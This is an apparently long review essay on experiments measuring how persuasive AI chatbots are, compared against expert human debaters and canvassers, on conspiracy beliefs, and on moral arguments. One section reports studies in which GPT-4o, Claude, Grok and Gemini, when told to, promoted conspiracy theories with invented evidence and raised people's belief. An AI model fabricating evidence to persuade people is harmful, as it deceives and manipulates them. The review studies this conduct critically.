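Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" instead of the number of claims. Strategies that scored higher on this were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90 and a narrower interval, from 0.55 to 1.00. This makes it less likely that the result came from the way GPT-4o counted claims. But people can feel that they have learned a lot from false or irrelevant facts.

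Even accuracy is a poor measure of argument quality. The rise in grades that the Nijmegen students read about could have been reported accurately and still have been weak evidence for the oral exam, because the switch to tutorials might explain it. To test whether people respond to how well an argument supports its conclusion, researchers would need to keep the number and accuracy of its claims fixed and vary only how well they support the conclusion. The *Levers* experiments didn't do this. A later experiment that slowed an AI to human speed tested the effect of the quantity of argument more directly, but not the effect of its quality.

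### An experiment in which conversation did not help

Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation a few months earlier. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and the other about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
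- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation that made direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

The control group read or chatted about board games. The first three approaches had similar effects, and the motivational interview tended to have the weakest, though Argyle and colleagues had expected it to be the most persuasive and the generic message the least. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. People moved towards their opponents' position but generally did not come to respect their opponents more.

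The two sets of experiments hardly disagree about tailoring. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would almost certainly have missed the 0.43-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a far larger sample. The motivational interview also resembles deep canvassing, because both begin by drawing out the person's own views. Deep canvassing was the least persuasive strategy in the *Levers* experiments.

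The disagreement about conversation is larger, but it partly depends on whether one compares absolute or relative effects. Argyle and colleagues would easily have detected a three-point advantage, as in the *Levers* experiments. But if conversation increases a message's effect by 41% to 52%, and a generic message moves opinions by three points, then conversation would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which is around the limit of what they could detect.

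Nearly all their participants were initially opposed or neutral, yet they moved by 4 points at most, compared with an average of 15.2 among initial opponents in the *Levers* experiments. Several differences might explain why their effects were so small. GPT-4 was an older model, and both topics were already divisive in the United States. Their conversations also took a few minutes at most and ended after six turns, whereas the British participants in *Levers* could continue for up to ten turns.

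The content of the conversations may matter too. To isolate the effect of interaction, Argyle and colleagues checked that the main arguments were similar across the four approaches, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues let the AI add material as the conversation went on. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets the AI present more facts, a conversation that presents the same facts as a single message should have little advantage. But Argyle and colleagues' check compared one-sentence summaries of the arguments, which don't show how many facts each conversation contained.

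Researchers could settle this by having some people talk to a chatbot and others read the transcripts. Both groups would see the same claims, but only the first could raise objections. If the readers changed their minds just as much, the advantage of conversation would come from what the AI said, and being able to answer back would add little.

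## AI compared with expert human persuaders

Another way to measure how much an AI gains from writing more is to limit it to what a person can type. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in a 2026 contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. The AI beat every group of humans by four to eight points at full speed, but tied with the best of them when slowed to human speed.

Earlier studies had found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. But Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that the humans in such comparisons often had no financial reason to try hard. The 2026 contest gave its human persuaders ample financial reason to do so. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

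### The human persuaders

In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions, each worded to include a drawback. One was to raise the state pension age, even if this would keep more people with demanding jobs at work into their late 60s. The researchers used six AI models across these experiments and instructed them all to persuade by providing information. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

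The table shows the five human groups. The "effect" column gives how far each group moved opinions compared with a neutral conversation, and the last column gives the AI's lead, both in percentage points.

| Group | Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes, bonuses | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
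| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes, bonuses | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 an hour, prizes, bonuses | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

To find the tournament winners, the researchers had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds, then invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group argued for the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

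In every group except the random laypeople, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of £15 per conversation, multiplied by how persuasive they were relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned a bonus of £7.50 per conversation.

Skill mattered among the humans, since the tournament winners moved opinions 2.5 points more than random laypeople did. But the debaters, who averaged almost nine years of competition and had researched the topics, did only about a point better than the winners, and the canvassers did no better than the winners.

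### The AI's lead

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. It won over 48% of initial opponents, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI was ahead on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

No individual human seems to have matched the AI either. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, the best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, about four below the AI. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the debaters held only about 18 conversations each before coaching and 25 after it. That is too few to measure one person's persuasiveness precisely, so the statistical model pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly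 above the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 such estimates if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how much each had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote about 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only an estimated 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

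### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that waited about as long as a debater before replying and wrote messages of about 51 words.

Controlling the delay was easy, but the models tended to overshoot or undershoot their word limits. Each day the researchers therefore gave each model a new target, calculated to bring its overall average into line with the debaters' by the end:

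target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the remaining conversations is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to the nearest tenth of a point. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 in the AI's, so either could be slightly more persuasive. The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. Because people were randomly assigned to one AI or the other, the restrictions must have caused nearly all of that difference.

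The slowed AI and the coached debaters were closely matched in total words as well as in words per message. Participants exchanged 6.4 rounds of messages with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the debaters. Multiplying rounds by average message length gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 290 for the debaters and 1,900 for the full-speed AI.

Typing speed may therefore explain much of why the AI won. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. Competitive debaters normally speak, and canvassers normally meet people in person. The results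 are good evidence about text chat, but a world champion arguing aloud might do considerably better against the AI.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that neither the debaters nor the AI had, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against such people.

### Counting claims again

The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the human groups and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The figure was about the same among the human groups alone and among the AI models alone. It was 75% when they counted only accurate claims.

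They plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. This seems more realistic than the straight line from the *Levers* experiments, where each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, removing 25 claims should have lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2.

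The R-squared of 0.89 is calculated from averages, which hide most of the differences between individual people and conversations, so it reveals little about how well the number of claims predicts whether a particular person will be persuaded. The experiments it covers had only four human groups, and even if the two measures were unrelated, four points would fit this well by chance about 6% of the time. The groups also differed in more than their use of facts. Tournament winners had already proved that they could persuade people, and if they cited more facts as well, the correlation would include the effect of whatever else they did well.

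The slowdown is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But it changed message length, the wait between messages and the number of claims all at once. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it; both ratings fell by about 12 points. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by six or seven points each, and found their partner more human-like. Some of the lost persuasion could therefore come from the tedium of waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences. Researchers could isolate the effect of the claims by having the AI write long, instant messages with few facts.

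One comparison suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have been doing something else well, such as choosing better facts or responding better to what people said.

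### Why more claims might persuade

Even if the number of claims matters, the experiments don't show why. As in the *Levers* experiments, people may be weighing each fact, or just taking a long list as a sign that their partner knows the subject. They may also be persuaded partly because they receive more claims than they can think of replies to.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, considers persuasion by facts good news for human reasonableness. He is right if people weigh the facts, but if they only count them, an AI could persuade them just as well with irrelevant ones. The accuracy figures don't support his view, since accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well (75%) than all claims together (89%). But with so few groups and models to compare, that gap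 could easily be chance.

### Two earlier contests

In an earlier contest, the AI wrote less than its human rivals. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, arguing for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, both human and AI, also received the participant's personal details, including age, education and political affiliation.

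When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, the odds were an estimated 22% higher than with a human, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 77% higher.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours personal details, but the difference could be due to chance. This result is easier to reconcile with the tiny benefit of personal information in the *Levers* experiments. The error did not affect the comparison with humans.

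The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans wrote more. GPT-4 therefore had no advantage in quantity, which may be why it had no clear lead when it wasn't given personal details. GPT-4 is also older than the models in the 2026 contest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the other contest, Liu and colleagues tested persuasion on questions with right answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for answering correctly. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them, arguing for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they argued for. The table shows how often people chose the answer that each kind of persuader argued for.

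| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62.4% when humans did, so Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by about twice as much. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy to 82.4%, and the humans' raised it to 78.0%.

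Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, nearly the same ratio as between the AI and the debaters in 2026. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", and that persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. Sounding confident may itself persuade people, or such words may only tend to accompany something else that does. In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used these words even more than Claude but was not clearly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first experiment.

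Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, while the humans' success stayed steady. Nearly all of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its false answers, they went along with Claude on 60.5% of questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They showed no such change after confidently rejecting a human's false answer.

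That is roughly how a sensible listener should treat a source that turns out to be unreliable. But quiz-takers could check the AI because they knew some of the answers. Someone hearing 37 claims about assisted suicide or the state pension may not recognise any of them as false.

### Donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation. Participants talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers recruited the canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They told Claude to present concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

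An earlier version of the paper reported that Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence over the neutral conversation, while the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more. That version described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the current abstract says more than three times. Both ratios are very uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could be far higher or not much above one. The difference of about 11 pence is more informative, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

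Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that the AI won but says that the paper "overstates its own results substantially", because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions to donate. This criticism is fair, since participants were giving away money they had just received and canvassers normally ask for much more. The firm's past donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36.

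Linch guesses that AI persuasion, broadly understood, falls between that of an average person and an average professional. This need not contradict the experiments, because Linch counts much more than conversation, including building relationships and influencing large audiences. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have affected the world so far. An AI could persuade people in every ten-minute chat and still have little influence if few people agree to chat with it.

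### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to answer the same questions again. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, and about five since the policy conversations with canvassers. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

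Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 bonus after about four and a half months. The earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the people who responded to the invitation may differ from those who ignored it. Still, the decline is consistent with the *Levers* and American election experiments, in which roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect remained after about a month.

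Who did the persuading also matters less as the effects fade. If the debaters' effect faded at the same rate as the AI's, the AI's lead over them would have shrunk from 4.6 points to about 0.7.

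## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

If people judge arguments by their quality, a chatbot arguing for something true should have an advantage, because it has better evidence to draw on. Conspiracy theories are a better test of this than political opinions, because most popular conspiracy theories are false, while political questions may have no true answer. When researchers allowed chatbots to lie, the chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. When the researchers told one to use only accurate claims, it debunked the theories about as well as before but was much less effective at promoting them.

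### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment tested only debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and what they found convincing about it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that person's evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64. The effect was still there two months later.

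Influential theories held that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had not been compelling or specific enough. Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis* that earlier research on corrections mostly had to use fixed texts. A leaflet about the September 11 attacks, for example, may not mention the detail that convinced a particular reader. Dollman also notes that the conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories other than the one discussed.

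In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that others could not easily reproduce some of their figures. They then found that their analysis code had applied different screening rules from those described in the paper. A mistake in merging code had also added stray rows to the public dataset.

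Screening decides whose answers count, so including people who named a theory but doubted it, for example, would change the average. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The journal was still evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice.

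Other experiments are the best reason to think that the finding survives. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work had suggested that corrections could backfire, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result twice. The original researchers have also found similar effects in further trials. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 789 Americans, recruited in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when some Democrats thought it was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to a chatbot reduced these beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else.

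In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand report similar success with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked no better than tailoring it to the information they lacked. The ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also describes a lasting reduction in those beliefs.

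### Whether the AI label helps

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people believe a chatbot's corrections because they regard machines as neutral. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o for two rounds, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The label made no detectable difference, and neither did a more human-like writing style.

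Of the people told that their AI partner was an expert, 45% later described the partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little for the researchers to tell. More people dropped out when told they had an expert (47.5%) than when told they had an AI (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit had kept their original belief.

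Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts are what persuade people. However, "expert" is itself an impressive label, so their experiment shows that an AI and an expert are about equally convincing, not that the source doesn't matter. The experiment in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) also included a "layperson" label. Labelling ChatGPT a human expert increased its effect, but labelling it ChatGPT did not. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, another trial, concludes that its chatbot succeeded even though people knew it was an AI. Together these results make it unlikely that debunking depends on a special trust in machines, though a respected source may still help.

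None of these experiments can show whether true arguments persuade better than false ones, because the chatbot always argued against dubious beliefs. It might have been just as convincing if it had argued for them.

### The same chatbot arguing for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories. The January version, titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered three experiments with 2,724 Americans. The July revision added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

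Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. Comparing firm believers with firm sceptics would have been less informative, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for its side.

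The conversations in the first three experiments typically lasted five to six minutes. There was no neutral conversation for comparison, but drift cannot explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the percentage of the chatbot's supporting claims that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. A dash means the figure is not available.

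| Chatbot | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% | – |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% | – |
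| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% | – |

In the first two experiments, promoting and debunking the theory had about the same effect. Despite OpenAI's safeguards, the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

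According to the theory of one-sided evidence, these participants would not have moved away from the truth on average if they had properly allowed for hearing only one side. Most had little reason to do so. The consent form warned that the study might contain inaccurate information, but in the first experiment both groups rated their chatbot near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased.

In the first experiment, people also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pattern held overall. Its abstract says that people rated the promoting chatbots as more informative and collaborative, but an analysis pooling all four experiments found higher ratings for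 debunking.

### Large changes and corrections

Debunking's one advantage was that it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting the theory moved 7% that far. The later experiments found the same pattern.

Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. Part of that advantage could come from the scale, though, because participants started at 55 out of 100 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points. Conspiracy theories may also be easier to refute than to prove, since a single fact can show that a suspect was in another city, while proving a plot usually takes many facts.

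People rated their belief again after the conversation, and the researchers then told everyone in the promoting group that the AI might have lied to them. A second AI rebutted the false claims from that conversation, and people rated their belief a third time. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% confidence in the aircraft theory finished at 10%.

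So people could be talked out of a belief they had held for only a few minutes. But the correction came immediately, with a written admission that the AI had probably misled them, which a real propagandist would not provide. People who heard the false case and then the correction also ended up more inclined to believe the theory than those who heard only the debunking, which lowered belief by 12.1 points. In the second experiment, belief fell by 3.2 points after the false case and correction, and by 12.9 points after the debunking alone. Hearing the false case first may have had some lasting influence, but the correction focused on particular false claims and may have been a weaker case against the theory.

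### Requiring accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average promoting effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking remained about as effective.

This happened partly because the chatbot made no real attempt to promote the theory in 14.8% of the promoting conversations. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the chatbot did follow instructions, its effect was roughly 7.6 points, still only 64% of the standard model's. The paper's discussion attributes the decline largely to the chatbot's failure to comply, but these figures suggest that weaker persuasion in the other conversations accounts for somewhat more than half of it.

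The comparison with the second experiment needs some care because the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and the average participant was about 59 in the second and 48 in the third. They did not preregister the third experiment separately, though it reused the second's registered design with only the instructions changed. Within the third experiment, however, they randomly assigned which side each participant heard, and debunking moved people more than twice as far as promoting did.

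The remaining 4.6 points show that accurate claims can still mislead. A chatbot arguing for the aircraft theory could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, but leave out that cloud seeding has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Among the promoting conversations in the standard GPT-4o experiment, even the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking each claim separately would therefore miss a lot of deception.

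When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instruction in roughly 90% or more of conversations. Whether truth had an advantage therefore depended heavily on which company's model people talked to.

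Whether true arguments persuade better also depends on what the person running the chatbot wants. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which conversations with AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in misinformation. Letting people search the internet themselves had about as large an effect.

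### What people said they would share

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a much clearer advantage on this measure. It reduced the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points.

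Promoting the theory had much less effect than debunking it. Claude and Grok each increased the proportion of people willing to share a supporting post by a little under 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini had no clear effect. Among conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking shifted posting about three times as much as promoting did. The paper's ratio of 28 to 1 for the full sample is inflated by conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

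Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits another finding, that debunking still had more effect on posts among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side. But the first proportion fell by 23.9 points, so at least that share of people must have been willing to support a theory they were unsure about before the conversation. They may have become more cautious because they heard specific objections that other users could raise. The posts were also imaginary, so nobody had to face an audience.

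### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

The similar effects in the first two experiments have two plausible explanations. People may weigh the evidence sensibly but be unable to check it during the conversation. An invented laboratory report would then persuade them as much as a real one, as it should if they have no reason to doubt it. Or, as in the political experiments, they may respond only to the appearance of evidence, such as a long list of facts.

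Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the first, more encouraging view. Costello and colleagues are less optimistic, calling the process "truth-blind from the receiver's side" because people cannot check claims during a conversation.

The accuracy instruction gives Stafford's view some support. It barely changed the average number of substantive claims per conversation, which was 12.6 in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third. If people were mainly impressed by the amount of apparent evidence, promoting should have stayed almost as persuasive, but it became much less so, as one would expect if people noticed that the true evidence for a false theory wasn't very good. However, those averages combine promoting and debunking. The chatbot may also have sounded less confident when it had to stick to the truth, and people could have reacted to that.

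Other findings suggest that people respond to cues about the source. People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, though frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Relying on trust in the source may still be reasonable when people cannot check the claims themselves.

A chatbot may not always need to present evidence to weaken a belief, either. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they were less convinced of it afterwards. Some may already have had doubts that they had never stopped to consider.

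To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how well the chatbot's claims would support the conclusion if true, while keeping their number, length and tone the same, as with the political experiments. Here they should also vary whether the claims are true. Strong true evidence for a false theory is hard to find, so they should include some conspiracies that really happened. The table gives the expected results for people who cannot check the claims.

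| What the chatbot says | If people weigh evidence | If people respond to its appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and true | Large effect | Large effect |
| Relevant but false | Large effect | Large effect |
| True but irrelevant | Little effect | Large effect |
| False and irrelevant | Little effect | Large effect |

The researchers could then give a random half of the participants ten minutes with a search engine before the final rating. If people weigh evidence and had only lacked a way to check it, the relevant false claims should lose most of their effect, while the relevant true ones should keep theirs. If the false claims kept their effect, the researchers would need to examine the search records to see whether people had searched for the truth and missed it or had never tried to check.

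## How far arguments move moral beliefs

Moral questions can't be settled by looking up facts alone. Whether eating meat is wrong depends partly on facts, such as how farms treat animals, and partly on values that people often hold without being able to argue for them. This might make moral beliefs unusually hard to shift, since defeating an argument for a belief does little to weaken it if the person never relied on that argument. It might also leave people unable to answer arguments against their beliefs.

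Both philosophers and chatbots have changed what people call right and wrong. But most of the chatbot experiments involved situations about which participants probably had no settled view.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence on human-written philosophy comes from four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) had about half of the discussion groups spend a week on the ethics of eating meat and the rest on charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against factory farming, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an advocacy video. Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected these students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, and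 expected no detectable difference.

About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus dining records for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

The assignment was not fully random. In spring the researchers controlled enrolment so that students sorted themselves into paired groups more or less by chance, but they could not do this in autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Purchases made with the vouchers showed no effect, as 10% of the students who used one in each group bought something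 without meat.

The charity groups read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries instead of saving a life. They were no more likely than the meat groups to condemn luxury spending, and they were less inclined to say they would avoid it. The researchers had picked meat partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable, so the success with meat may not carry over to other moral questions.

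*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), a follow-up with 730 students, found that agreement rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% a few days after the class. Among the 113 students with usable purchase records, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, but it hardly changed among 226 students outside the courses. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians this time, and their students cut back on meat about as much as students taught by vegetarians.

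Half of the classes watched footage of factory farms, which made no detectable difference to opinions. Purchases fell from 30% to 21% with the film and from 30% to 25% without it, though the second drop was barely statistically significant. So reading and discussion probably had some effect by themselves, but discussion includes more than argument. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

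Students' survey answers were a poor guide to what they bought. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who called eating meat unethical included meat, compared with 26% of purchases by students who did not.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. In a similar experiment at Occidental College, economics students learned about the effects of meat on climate and health, and then bought less meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that this drop had nearly disappeared by the end of the academic year, but the experimenters later reported a reduction lasting three years.

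### Arguments for giving to charity

Charitable giving allows a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly assign a short text and see whether people donate real money. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child helped by donations, both together, and an unrelated text. In this line of research, moving stories raised donations, but *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) reports that Schwitzgebel and his collaborators failed several times to write an argument that did the same.

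Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to anyone who could write an argument that increased charitable donations. They received 90 entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists, and selected 20. All five finalists increased donations relative to the control text, by about 45% on average. Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. According to *What types of argument convince people* (2024), their text says that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and then asks readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight.

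The ranking of the finalists is uncertain because the gaps between the best three were small enough to be chance. The winning text contains a real argument, that distance should not matter so much, but it also makes parents imagine their own child going blind. The experiment doesn't show whether readers responded to the argument or to the image.

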